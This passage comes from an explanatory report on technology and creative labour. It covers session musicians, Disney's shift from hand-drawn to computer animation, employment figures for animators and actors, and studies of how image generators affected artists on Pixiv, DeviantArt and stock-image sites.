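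Making a recording also doesn't guarantee an income from it. Musicians who own their recordings can license them to films, advertisements and games without giving a label a share. But the Future of Music Coalition, quoted in The Billfold's *The Future of Music Coalition Responds to the “Creative Apocalypse” Story* (2015), pointed out that they have to find the buyers themselves in a crowded market. Nobody seems to have counted how many programmers and solo producers made a living, or how many of them were displaced players.

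### Did musicians do well after 1999?

Steven Johnson's *The Creative Apocalypse That Wasn't*, published in the *New York Times Magazine* in August 2015, argued that creative careers were thriving in the digital economy. His account starts in 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster appeared and people began to download music without paying. The Future of Music Coalition, a non-profit organisation that studies musicians' livelihoods, replied in *Musicians and the Digital Age* (2015), an article for the musicians' union, that he had misread the official data.

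| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians, music directors and composers on payrolls | 1999–2014 | +15% |
| The same, without reclassified schoolteachers | 1999–2014 | −11% |
| Self-employed musicians | 2001–2014 | +45% |
| Businesses of independent artists, writers and performers | 2002–2012 | almost +40% |
| Total revenue of those businesses | 2002–2012 | +60% |
| Paid employees of those businesses | 2002–2012 | −30% |

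Johnson's 15% increase is wrong because, as the Coalition noticed, only the 2014 figure included school band and choir directors. In StatsChat's *Changing who you count* (2015), the statistician Thomas Lumley traced the change through the payroll survey, whose estimate of music directors and composers in schools rose from 390 in 2008 to 6,000 in 2009 and 16,880 in 2011. Each year's estimate combined three years of replies, so a single reclassification looked like three years of rapid growth. Without the teachers, the total fell from about 53,000 to 47,000.

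That correction doesn't prove there were fewer musicians, because the payroll survey omits the self-employed, as Johnson acknowledged. His figure for self-employed musicians comes from a commercial data firm and doesn't show how much they earned from playing.

The business figures are less encouraging than Johnson suggested. If revenue rose by 60% and the number of businesses by 40%, average revenue per business rose by only about 14% in ten years. Johnson described a 25% rise over the same decade as roughly matching inflation, so the average business took in less in real terms. The Coalition's count of paid employees fell from 58,828 to 41,117, but it includes writers and some athletes, and some of those who left the payroll may have become self-employed.

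The best check came that November from the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts agency. It used a household survey that includes the self-employed and had not changed its definition of musicians. According to Createquity's *Are You Better Off Today Than You Were 15 Years Ago?* (2016), musicians' share of the workforce had stayed about the same since 1999, so their number had neither collapsed nor grown much faster than the number of other workers.

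Earnings are harder to judge. Johnson reported that the average income of songwriters and music directors rose by nearly 60%, but this is the occupational group that had absorbed the teachers. Createquity says the household survey showed musicians' real incomes rising faster than other workers', with large swings from year to year. Periodic Arts' *More on the Apocalypse that Was or Wasn't* (2015) summarises the same analysis differently, saying that earnings had declined and were below the national average, although real earnings had grown. Average real income probably rose, but a few high earners could account for the increase.

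Johnson also argued that concerts had made up for lost record sales. By his figures, worldwide concert revenue rose from about $10 billion in 1999 to almost $30 billion in 2014, while recorded-music revenue fell from nearly $60 billion in today's money to about $15 billion. The increase was smaller than the loss, and the Coalition objected that promoters report concert revenue voluntarily. In the Coalition's 2012 survey of musicians, 28% said their live income had risen over five years and 28% said it had fallen. The Recording Academy's *Music Creators, It's Apocalypse Now* points out that songwriters and producers don't tour. Many session players don't either.

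### Production tools and file-sharing

Johnson and the Coalition were arguing mainly about distribution. A synthesiser reduces the number of players on a record, while file-sharing and streaming can reduce the record's earnings and therefore the budget for the next one. Violinists lose sessions in both cases, but streaming can also cut musicians' pay without changing how they make music. In 2019, Hollywood players feared that it would shrink their residuals.

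Timing distinguishes the effects of synthesisers and drum machines from those of file-sharing only in the early years. New York recording contracts fell in 1983–84, fifteen years before Napster, so file-sharing cannot explain that fall. By 1999 synthesisers and drum machines had been in studios for two decades, so Johnson's comparison misses most of their effect on session work. Home recording software then spread at the same time as file-sharing.

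Createquity reports that investment in new music fell by 28% in real terms between 1999 and 2014, while investment in films, television programmes and books held steady or grew. Film and television also adopted cheaper digital tools in those years, which suggests that music investment fell mainly because of lost record sales, although investment does not measure musicians' jobs.

There is no causal estimate of how many jobs synthesisers, drum machines, samplers or recording software destroyed or created. A researcher could compare string players, whose sound synthesisers imitate, with lead singers, whom they did not replace, since falling record sales affected both groups, but no study appears to have made this comparison.

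## Computer animation and hand-drawn animators

Animators are easier to count than session musicians, because most people who drew American animated features worked for a few large studios around Los Angeles, many under contracts with one union. Computers first changed how studios coloured their drawings, around 1990. From 1995, computer-animated films competed with hand-drawn ones.

An 80-minute film has 115,200 frames. Studios often showed each drawing for two frames, so a character who never left the screen would have needed 57,600 drawings. The animator sketched the main poses of a movement, called key drawings, and assistants called in-betweeners made the drawings between them. Clean-up artists traced the rough sketches in exact lines. Brian Clift, who did this job on *The Prince of Egypt*, explained in Animation Magazine's *Clean-up Artists* (2012) that several animators drew each character,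 all a little differently, so without clean-up the audience would have seen "a very large family of brothers" instead of one character. Inkers then copied the lines onto transparent sheets called cels, painters coloured them, and camera operators photographed them frame by frame over a painted background.

Around 1990 Disney replaced cels with the Computer Animation Production System, which it had developed with Pixar, then a small computer company. Operators scanned the finished drawings, coloured them on a screen and combined them with the backgrounds digitally. This eliminated inking, cel painting and most camera work, but artists still made every drawing on paper. Other studios followed over the next fifteen years.

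By then, inkers and painters in Los Angeles had lost most of their television work to cheaper labour abroad. After the union lost a ten-week strike in 1982, studios sent nearly all television animation and ink-and-paint work overseas, according to the union's own history, The Animation Guild's *The ’50s through the ’90s*. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the union had lost more than half its members in five years as production moved to the Far East.

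Digital ink and paint arrived when feature animation was booming. Disney's animation staff grew from 125 in 1985 to 1,500 in 1995, mainly because films such as *The Little Mermaid* and *The Lion King* were very successful. The studio needed many more people to draw, though it no longer needed anyone to paint cels. Nobody appears to have counted how many painters lost their jobs and how many learned to colour on a screen.

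### Animation without drawings

Pixar's *Toy Story* (1995) was the first feature film made entirely with computer animation. In this method, a modeller builds each character as a three-dimensional shape in software. A rigger gives it a digital skeleton, with controls that bend an elbow or raise an eyebrow. The animator sets these controls at the important moments of a movement, and the computer calculates the positions in between, which the animator then adjusts. Lighting artists place virtual lamps, and effects artists simulate fire, smoke and water. Finally, the software calculates how each frame looks from a virtual camera.

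All the animators move the same computer model, so the character looks consistent without clean-up. But this method creates new problems. A pose that looks excellent from the front can look terrible from the side, according to Animation World Network's *From Pencils to Pixels*, and an arm can pass through a body. Fixing such collisions became a separate job, called finaling.

*Can Computers Create Art?* says that computer animation is still extremely labour-intensive and needs artists for almost every detail, but a single film could need fewer of them. Ann Daly, head of feature animation at DreamWorks, told Animation Magazine (2003) that a computer-animated film took about 100 fewer people than one that combined drawing and computer animation. Her studio had let about that many people go. If the crew fell from 500 to 400, for example, studios would have to make 25% more films to keep employment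 level.

### Disney gives up drawing

Disney's animation division had 2,200 employees in 1998, more than it could afford when it had fewer hits, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Taipei Times (2005). The Los Angeles Times' *Disney Confirms Animation Cuts* reported that Disney cut 500 animation jobs in 2001 and reduced animators' salaries by 30–50%. The next year Disney announced up to 265 more job cuts in Burbank, California, but said it would keep making hand-drawn films.

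Disney changed its plans in April 2003, when David Stainton, the new president of its animation division, told more than 525 employees that the studio would stop making hand-drawn films for the foreseeable future. Disney closed its studios in Paris, Orlando and Tokyo, and two-thirds of the division's staff eventually lost their jobs. If that share applies to the 1998 staff, nearly 1,500 jobs disappeared. Times Higher Education's *Pen succumbs to power of pixel* also lists Canada among the closures.

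The first cuts came two years before Disney abandoned hand-drawn animation, so computers cannot be the whole explanation. Salaries had risen in the 1990s when DreamWorks recruited heavily from Disney, and Disney's later films earned too little to support them. The last nine animated films that Disney had made or acquired by 2005 took in a combined $758.3 million, less than *The Lion King* alone. Disney was also moving work abroad, and had the sequel *Jungle Book 2* animated in Australia.

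Executives blamed hand-drawn animation for part of the decline in ticket sales. *Thinking Animation*, an animation textbook, similarly argues that audiences came to see computer-animated films as richer and more exciting, which made hand-drawn films look flat. If so, computers displaced animators partly by changing what people wanted to watch, and cheaper drawings would not have saved their jobs. David Koenig argued instead in *Suspended Animation* (2003), a column on a Disney fan site, that a film's story mattered far more than its technique. *Can Computers Create Art?* gives this view some support by calling Disney's first computer-animated film after the change, *Chicken Little* (2005), a dud. Disney returned to hand-drawn animation for *The Princess and the Frog* (2009), but the revival did not last.

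### Who got the computer jobs

How well an artist's skills transferred depended on the job. The table combines accounts by Kevin Koch, the union's president, in Animation Magazine and by Frank Gladstone, a DreamWorks training manager, in Animation World Network.

| Job on a hand-drawn film | Closest computer job | Prospects of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Animator | Character animator | Many moved |
| Background painter | Lighting artist | Good, because both jobs require an eye for light |
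| Effects animator | Effects artist | Difficult, because the new job involved programming |
| Clean-up artist | Finaling | Some moved, and others became animators |
| Digital ink-and-paint artist | Compositor, who combines layers of an image | Poor, as most of the work disappeared |

Computers created the role of digital ink and paint around 1990, but by 2003 Koch called it "a completely lost job category" for anyone who could not move into compositing. In-betweening was disappearing too, and one Californian animation school had decided not to teach it because its students would not find jobs.

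Disney spent $1 million on retraining and offered its artists a six-month computer course. Stainton told Animation World Network that half the crew of *Chicken Little* were retrained traditional animators, and *Making The Leap*, a conference presentation on the programme, gives the same figure. Computer Graphics World's *The Sky's the Limit* describes 18 months of training, which probably included work on the film.

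Retrained artists made up half the crew of *Chicken Little*, but that does not show what share of the people who had lost drawing jobs retrained. Even if the film had employed 400 people, its 200 retrained artists would have equalled only one in eleven of the division's staff in 1998. The share who retrained was higher, because others worked on later films or at other studios, but it is unknown.

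Some animators learned the new skills but still didn't get positions. According to Koenig's anonymous sources, 13 retrained animators competed in the summer of 2003 for the last six positions on *Chicken Little*. Managers had trained more people than they needed because they expected most to fail, but everyone did well. By then the studio had also hired animators from its visual effects unit. If this account is right, the seven who missed out were capable of the work, but there were too few openings.

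One of the seven, James Lopez, later worked as an animator on computer-animated features. The Animation Guild (2014) reprinted a reader's question about why Disney had assigned him and others to its hand-drawn staff even though they could also animate by computer. The reader suspected age discrimination, and the union's representative also blamed studio politics. Disney's layoffs of April 2013 hit the hand-drawn department hard, according to Laughing Place's *Disney Guts Hand-Drawn Animation Department with Recent Layoffs* (2013).

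The union ran the largest known retraining programme, using a federal grant to train 800 members in software such as Maya, a standard 3D animation program. Its business representative, Steve Hulett, said that most traditional animators were adapting, but that hundreds of those offered classes had eventually been laid off. Neither the union nor the studios seem to have published how many people completed their courses or found computer jobs afterwards. Gladstone said that some animators had to change careers.

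### The union's figures for Los Angeles

The animators' union, now called the Animation Guild, has published both membership and employment figures, which are not interchangeable.

| Date | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Members | 800 |
| 1998 | Members | 2,700 |
| Around 2000 | Members | 1,700 |
| Fourth quarter of 2008 | People employed | 2,376 |
| Fourth quarter of 2010 | People employed | 2,698 |
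| Fourth quarter of 2013 | People employed | 2,924 |

Membership of the animators' union fell by 37% after 1998, before Disney abandoned hand-drawn animation. The Los Angeles Business Journal, which reported the fall, said studios were buying cheaper programmes from Asia and hiring animators as freelancers. The union's president said total animation production was at a record high, so weak demand for cartoons cannot explain the decline.

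Employment then rose by 23% between 2008 and 2013, according to The Animation Guild's *2013* (2014). Animation Magazine puts 2013 employment higher, at more than 3,350, probably because it counts everyone who worked at any time that year.

The Animation Guild did not divide its figures by technique, but in its *Employment and Employment Distribution* (2008), Hulett guessed that computer animation accounted for 80–85% of the jobs at DreamWorks and 70–75% at Disney's feature studio, even while Disney was making the hand-drawn *The Princess and the Frog*. Television studios in Los Angeles still employed people to draw, mostly designs and storyboards, the sketches that plan each scene. Staff numbers at these studios were falling in 2008 but later recovered.

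Even these drawing jobs changed. The Animation Guild's *Who's Working in What Classifications* (2010) reports that studios expected designers and storyboard artists with screen tablets to produce more in less time. Storyboard artists could now time their own scenes, which took work from the directors who specialised in timing.

The union's figures leave out non-union employers, including Sony's production studio and most games companies, so they understate the growth of computer animation. They also cannot show whether hand-drawn animators who left the union found work in games.

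### National employment and pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts animators together with special effects artists and people who make images for games and advertisements. The table gives its payroll figures.

| Year | Jobs | Jobs in film and video | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 31,120 | – | $41,130 |
| 2002 | 34,150 | 5,940 | $43,980 |
| 2005 | 23,790 | 5,640 | $50,290 |
| 2011 | 28,400 | 8,180 | $60,830 |
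| 2017 | 29,860 | 9,450 | $70,530 |
| 2022 | 35,990 | 16,700 | $98,950 |

The collapse of internet companies is a more likely cause of the 30% fall in jobs between 2002 and 2005 than the end of hand-drawn animation. Film and video accounted for only 300 of the 10,360 lost jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* show that software publishers cut these jobs by half and computer design firms by more than a third. Artists in general were also struggling in 2002, when the National Endowment for the Arts counted 128,000 of them as unemployed, 54,000 more than in 2000.

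The trend depends heavily on the starting year. Glendale Community College cites an increase of nearly 85% in the number of digital artists in Los Angeles between 2000 and 2005, to 3,870. But the Bureau had counted 4,550 there in 2002, so the number fell by 15% from 2002 to 2005.

Film and video jobs nearly tripled between 2002 and 2022. Games and streaming probably contributed to the occupation's growth, but the data do not count either separately. Software publishers, which include many games companies, employed 3,620 of these artists in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, and 4,990 in 2022. Film and video includes most programmes for streaming services, along with cinema and traditional television.

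Total employment rose much less than film employment, and the increase after 2017 is uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* gives a relative standard error of 9.5%, so the true total could plausibly have been from 29,300 to 42,700. That edition also used a narrower definition that no longer covered "other visual images", which may be why the number in advertising fell from 2,540 in 2017 to 810 in 2022. The Bureau cautions that its estimates are of limited use for tracking change.

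A larger omission is the self-employed, whom the payroll survey doesn't count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multimedia Artists and Animators* reported a total of 66,500 jobs in 2010 and said that most of these artists worked for themselves.

For those on payrolls, median pay in 2022 was 141% higher than in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001). Consumer prices rose by about 70% over the same period, so the real gain was roughly 40%. It was about 30% at the tenth percentile and 45% at the ninetieth, so inequality increased, but far less than a superstar effect would produce. Part of the gain may come from the narrower definition and from a shift of jobs to California, where wages were higher. None of these figures show what former hand-drawn animators earned.

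### Insecure work in visual effects

In the 1990s Disney gave many animators long contracts. By 2010 its feature studio was using what Hulett called the visual effects model, hiring people when a film needed them and laying them off when it no longer did.

The union's figures for 2013 show that employment can grow while jobs remain insecure. DreamWorks laid off more than 300 people early that year. Disney hired many of them to finish *Frozen*, then made layoffs of its own in the autumn, so an animator could have lost two jobs that year. Yet union employment rose 7% over the year and reached a record.

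Rhythm & Hues, a Los Angeles effects company, had taught hand-drawn animators to work in three dimensions. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2013, the same month its work on *Life of Pi* won an Academy Award. Strong demand for effects did not guarantee companies a profit or workers a steady job, because companies usually agreed to a fixed price for a film's shots and could end up paying for the extra work when a director asked for changes.

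Larger companies were vulnerable too. Stop Motion Magazine, citing a Deadline investigation, reports that Technicolor, which owned the effects house MPC, collapsed in 2025 and laid off 4,500 people within 24 hours.

### Film and television performers

Before generative AI, digital technology affected most actors by changing how studios made and sold films, and seldom replaced their performances. Digital cameras came into wide use in the 2000s. In *Technology Adoption and Career Concerns*, Goehring, Mezzanotti and Ravid (2024) found that first-time directors were more than three times as likely to shoot digitally as very experienced ones. Digital shooting grew rapidly after 2007, when cinemas and production companies agreed on how to finance digital projectors, because studios no longer needed to print every film for distribution. Cheaper production could have created more roles, but the study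 does not measure actors' employment or pay.

*The Impact of the Internet on Employment and Income* (Viviano, 2018) uses earnings reported to the benefit plans of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen performers' union, to track the number of roles from 2001 to 2014. By 2014 about 3% of the roles under union film and television contracts were in digital media, mostly in low-budget productions. Digital distribution may have had a larger indirect effect, because television networks ordered more programmes to compete with streaming services.

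Viviano, who works for the union, concludes that total pay rose but that most of the benefit went to stars. Producers bid up stars' pay, while easier entry brought more competition for ordinary parts. Online services also paid residuals for old programmes, but new programmes tended to have shorter lives, which reduced the average residual per job. Most performers' earnings rose little or fell, and their incomes varied more from year to year.

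This resembles the superstar effect of early television, but the evidence is weaker. Viviano has no unaffected comparison group and gives no figures for the gap between stars and other performers. He also counts roles rather than actors, so an actor with three small parts counts three times, and more roles may not mean that more actors could make a living.

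## Image generators on art-sharing and stock-image sites

An image generator can turn a short written description, called a prompt, into a finished picture, whereas computer animation still needs artists to pose every character. Several generators reached the public within a few months in 2022, and economists have used logs from art-sharing and stock-image sites to study how artists responded.

Most of these generators used a method called diffusion. Developers add random noise to a large collection of captioned pictures and train a neural network to estimate the noise, with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until an image emerges. Each run normally starts from different noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time. This hardly matters for a single illustration, but a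 comic has to show the same character with the same hair and clothes in every panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows two pictures from one prompt with different clothes and different fittings on a guitar. Later tools have largely solved this problem. Users can train a small add-on to a generator on pictures of one character, and leading models since 2025 accept reference pictures and can usually keep a character recognisable from one image to the next. Comic artists are therefore probably much more exposed to competition from image generators today than they were in 2022.

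### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, with more than 100 million registered users. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription service, with prices starting at $10 a month. Other generators were already available, but this one was much better at the style Pixiv's users wanted. In November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new comics. Kim and colleagues used this gap in a difference-in-differences analysis that compared illustrators with comic artists, who were less affected.

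The data cover posts from April 2021 to March 2023 by about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had used the site before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of these incumbents used AI to make more than half of their later posts. Some of the others may have used it for sketches, which the data do not capture. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted nearly 90% of the AI images. The newcomers who relied on AI posted about 15 works a month, ten times as many as the average incumbent. The true rate of adoption among incumbents may be higher, because an incumbent who opened a second account for AI pictures would count as a newcomer.

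After the launch, incumbent illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists (95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%, calculated from the standard error). The average illustrator had been posting roughly one and a half works a month, so this is about one fewer every six months.

Changes in uploads varied widely around the average. The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists used AI to help with sketches or details, but they have no direct evidence of this.

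Artists with money at stake also seem to have reacted more strongly. Among those who linked to commercial websites in most of their posts, illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3% relative to comic artists', compared with 9.4% among everyone else. But much of that 14.3% comes from commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12% relative to other comic artists' after the launch. The same estimates imply a smaller increase for commercial illustrators, of about 6% relative to other illustrators. The result is better evidence that commercial illustrators missed out on growth than that they withdrew from the site.

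Viewers on Pixiv bookmark the works they like, and the site records the date of each bookmark. The number of bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5–32.4% relative to comics, much more than uploads did. This estimate is less certain than the one for uploads, because bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute the earlier divergence to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022. Some viewers may also have switched from illustrations to comics, which would make the estimate overstate illustrators' losses.

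If AI images were drawing attention away, the effect should be strongest where they were most common. Much of the art on Pixiv depicts characters from existing franchises, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact. For each major franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. An increase of ten AI illustrations per hundred earlier ones was associated with about 11% fewer bookmarks per post but only about 1.5% fewer uploads, and the relationship with uploads was not statistically significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.075). Competition from AI images therefore explains the loss of attention much better than artists' decisions to post less.

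Some illustrators tried to avoid competing with AI. Artists label their posts with tags, such as "black hair", so that viewers can find them. Before the launch, about 20% of the tags used by the illustrators most exposed to AI were ones that AI users later favoured. Afterwards, these illustrators reduced that share by about two percentage points. Illustrators in the most crowded franchises began to draw characters from a wider range of franchises.

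These results cover only the first six months after NovelAI's launch. In May 2023 Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI images, which may have eased the competition, but the generators have also improved greatly since then.

### Digital artists on DeviantArt

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied the launch of an image generator that also set off a dispute over consent. On 11 November 2022, the art site DeviantArt introduced its own generator, DreamUp, and made all the art on the site available as training data by default. It reversed the default two days later, but many artists closed their accounts or stopped posting in protest. In January 2023, artists sued DeviantArt and two AI companies for copyright infringement.

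Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who post photographs of objects they make, such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. Image generators can imitate digital paintings but cannot make physical objects. The site had featured work by all these artists before 2021, and none labelled any of their work as AI-generated. After DreamUp arrived, the number of works the digital artists published each month fell by 21% relative to the craft artists.

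The size of this fall depends on the statistical method. A simple linear model gives 12%, which is not statistically significant, and versions that limit the influence of extreme cases give between 10% and 19%. Craft artists posted slightly more after the launch, so only part of the gap reflects a decline among digital artists. However, the data exclude artists who had closed their accounts before Lin collected them, an important bias that makes the decline look smaller.

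The larger fall on DeviantArt may be consistent with the 10.1% fall on Pixiv. Lin's sample consists of artists DeviantArt had featured, while the Pixiv study includes everyone. Since Pixiv's most productive illustrators reduced their uploads most, one could expect a sample of prominent artists to show a larger effect.

DeviantArt's artists do not seem to have lost their audience as Pixiv's did. Favourites, the site's nearest equivalent to bookmarks, fell by about 6% per work in Lin's preferred model, which is not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 21% fall to a 12% rise. A linear model shows a significant 22% fall, but Lin attributes it to a small number of extremely popular works.

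### Whether artists stopped working

An artist who posts less on one website may be making less art or keeping work off that site. To tell which, Lin examined 1,467 of the artists who also had a professional Instagram account. Digital artists in this group reduced their DeviantArt posts by 24% relative to craft artists, but their Instagram posts by only 6%, which is not significantly different from zero. Lin concludes that they withheld work from DeviantArt rather than producing less.

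The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The group included only 170 craft artists, and the confidence interval for Instagram ranges from a fall of about 18% to a rise of 8%, so the data are consistent with either no change in production or a substantial drop.

Posts on Instagram did not rise, so artists had not moved their work there either. Many had been posting to both sites, and most likely they kept posting to Instagram and stopped putting copies on DeviantArt. Works that artists posted on both sites had always attracted more likes on Instagram than those they posted only there, and the difference did not change after DreamUp launched, so artists were not keeping their best pictures off DeviantArt.

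Lin suggests two motives: fear that AI would imitate the artists' work and anger that DeviantArt had offered it for training. Instagram posts are often public too, so artists who only wanted to keep their work from AI developers would have had reason to stop posting there. Anger at DeviantArt fits the difference between the two sites better.

Evidence from LOFTER, a Chinese site, also points to a loss of trust. After LOFTER introduced an image generator in March 2023, artists published 40–50% fewer works, according to Lin's summary of a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose. Their output did not return to its earlier level after the site removed the generator. Competition from LOFTER's own tool cannot explain why it stayed lower, although artists still faced competition from other generators.

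A study of photographers offers a cleaner test of how people react when their work is used for training. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes the study, in which Christian Peukert and four co-authors examined Unsplash, a site for free stock photographs. In 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 labelled pictures for AI research, and the researchers compared photographers whose pictures were included with others on the site. Image generators became popular two years later, so photographers were not yet losing viewers to AI pictures.

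According to Lin's summary, the photographers in the set reduced their new uploads by about 40% and were more likely to leave the site. Professionals and the more popular photographers reacted most strongly. The new pictures from those who kept uploading had keywords more like those of existing pictures. Kim and colleagues point out that the site's editors had selected these photographers' work, so ordinary users may have reacted less.

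The fall on Unsplash is strong evidence that training alone can make artists withdraw their work. It doesn't show that they lost paid work, since Unsplash gives its pictures away, and no one knows whether they took fewer photographs or published them elsewhere. If the same motive caused part of the fall on Pixiv and DeviantArt, then in that part artists were choosing where to show their work, rather than being displaced in the sense of losing customers.

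### A stock-image marketplace

Data from stock-image sites come closer to measuring paid work, because customers pay to use the pictures. Journalists, bloggers and businesses search for something like "road rage" and license a photograph or illustration through a monthly subscription. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), a report for the Marketing Science Institute, studies one of the largest of these sites without naming it.

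In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if contributors labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. For legal reasons, the site continued to ban AI images that featured real brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, with 1,445 search terms where AI images were allowed, such as "tennis ball". The searches covered about 3.3 million images by 62,000 contributors.

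The table shows the estimated effects from the seventh month after the announcement onwards, relative to the brand names.

| Monthly figure for each search term | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active contributors | +89% | −22% |
| New images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images sold | −4.8 percentage points | −5.6 percentage points |

The 39% rise in sales given in the paper's introduction comes from reading a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage. The converted figures in the table are also approximate, because Goldberg and Lam added one to each count before taking logarithms. This distorts percentages where the counts are small, and the typical search term had only about five sales a month.

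Total sales grew, but the number of contributors grew faster, so new images sold per active contributor fell by roughly 22%. For images made without AI, sales per contributor fell by about 12%, even though more than a fifth of these contributors had left.

The site charges the same for every picture and its prices did not change, so sales grew without the price cuts that usually expand a market when a machine saves labour. Goldberg and Lam attribute the growth to better and more varied pictures. New images became less similar to those already on the site, and the spread of images within a search term increased by about 6%. The paper's introduction gives a much larger increase of 28–35%, depending on the measure. Images made without AI became slightly less varied, probably because some of their creators had left.

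Those who left tended to be contributors whose pictures were less likely to sell. Goldberg and Lam trained software on earlier sales to predict an image's chance of selling, and after the change this score rose slightly even among images made without AI. But the counts do not track individuals. A photographer who switched entirely to AI appears in the table as one fewer contributor working without it, so the 22% fall overstates how many people left. It is also impossible to tell how much of the new business went to existing contributors who had switched and how much to newcomers.

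Some of the decline came before the site allowed AI images. In the first six months after the announcement, active contributors fell by about 14% and new images by 11%, relative to the brand names. Contributors may have left in protest or because they expected competition, as on DeviantArt. But sales also fell by 11%, and several generators were already open to the public, so some customers may have started making their own pictures. Goldberg and Lam consider this unlikely because the site's main attraction is its guarantee of where images come from and that customers may legally use them.

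Contributors who pictured people fared better than those who pictured objects or landscapes. In searches that mainly returned pictures of people, the number of new images made without AI fell by about 17%, compared with 23% in other searches, even though more AI images entered the searches for people. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture. A photographer can get one from a model more easily than an AI user can get one from a stranger who happens to resemble a generated face. The advantage may therefore depend as much on a legal rule as on what the software can draw. Specialised subjects were the most vulnerable, and in some of them AI images took over almost completely.

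### Artists who adopted the tools

The studies of Pixiv and DeviantArt concentrate on artists who did not use AI, but the results are much more favourable for those who did. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee followed more than 53,000 artists on a large art-sharing site, about 5,800 of whom adopted image generators. Adopters posted about seven extra works in the month they started and fifteen in the next. Their output then settled at a lower level, though still above what it was before adoption, and Zhou and Lee estimate the overall gain at 25%.

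Other users also liked the work more. The share of views that resulted in a favourite rose from about 2% before adoption to 3% six months afterwards. Favourites were more evenly distributed among adopters than among other artists, the opposite of a superstar effect.

If AI led non-adopters to post less, as it apparently did on Pixiv and DeviantArt, adopters would look more productive by comparison even if their own output hadn't changed. For example, if non-adopters cut their uploads by 20%, an adopter who posted as many works as before would seem to have gained 25%. The drop among non-adopters is unlikely to be the main explanation, because adopters' output jumped as soon as they started using the tools, but it could make the longer-term gain look larger than it was.

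Artists also chose when to adopt. A burst of enthusiasm could lead someone both to try a generator and to post more work that month, even if the generator itself had no effect on how much they posted. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this and got similar results, but no test can rule it out entirely.

On DeviantArt, Lin found an even larger gain, with adopters posting 55–60% more works, though a linear model's estimate of 37–39% is not statistically significant. About 11% of the artists in that sample used AI, which is similar to Zhou and Lee's share but far above the 0.5% on Pixiv. Part of the gap is due to definitions, since Lin counted anyone who had posted a single AI work by the end of 2023, while the Pixiv study counted only artists with AI works making up more than half of their posts by March 2023.

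The additional pictures were less original on average. Zhou and Lee used software to measure how much each work differed from earlier ones, and the adopters' average fell in both subject and style, though their most unusual subjects became more unusual. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, found the same pattern among 31,076 digital artists. Adopters produced more highly original works because they produced so much, but a smaller proportion of their work was highly original. A few prolific artists accounted for most of the increase at first. By the end of 2023 it was spread more widely, and the top tenth of adopters contributed about 23% of the most original works, down from nearly 35% before the generators appeared.

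These gains show that AI gave some incumbents more opportunities to make and show art. They do not simply offset the losses of non-adopters, because many of the pictures non-adopters had to compete with came from adopters and newcomers.

### What uploads and bookmarks say about income

Artists on Pixiv and DeviantArt mostly post free pictures to attract customers for something else, such as subscriptions, commissions, printed books or high-resolution downloads, so the number of uploads is a poor guide to earnings. Illustrators may post less when they are busy with commissions and more when they have lost clients and need new ones. Hobbyists also probably account for most uploads, since only 2.3% of Pixiv's incumbent illustrators linked to commercial websites in most of their posts.

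Bookmarks are more closely related to income, because an artist has to be noticed before anyone will pay. But the effect on income could be small, or slow to appear. A hypothetical illustrator has 200 subscribers who each pay $5 a month. Every month a tenth of them cancel, and 20 new ones replace them. If new subscriptions fall by 30%, in line with bookmarks, only 14 people join each month, and her income drops from $1,000 to about $860 after six months and eventually to $700. But if the viewers who stopped bookmarking her pictures would never have subscribed, she loses nothing. The Pixiv data don't include payments, so they can't show which outcome is closer to the truth.

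Among 252 DeviantArt artists who sold high-resolution downloads, Lin found no significant change in asking prices after DreamUp arrived. Asking prices don't measure income, though, and the estimate of downloads per work is too imprecise to be useful.

The stock-image figures are the most informative about income. Contributors to that site receive 33% of the net price of each licence, so if a customer pays $30 a month to use ten pictures, each picture earns its maker about $1 a month. Since every picture costs the same, a fall in sales normally means a fall in royalties. The 12% drop in sales per contributor working without AI therefore suggests a similar loss of royalties on new pictures. But Goldberg and Lam could see only whether a picture had ever sold, not how many times. Photographers may also still earn a good deal from pictures uploaded years ago.

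## Image generators and paid commissions

Online freelance marketplaces provide more direct evidence of artists' income than art-sharing sites do, because they record contracts and payments. A client posts a job, such as a logo or a book cover, freelancers bid for it, and the platform handles the payment. Most jobs are short, so a client who prefers an image generator can stop posting jobs, whereas an employer would have to dismiss someone.

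### Contracts and earnings on Upwork

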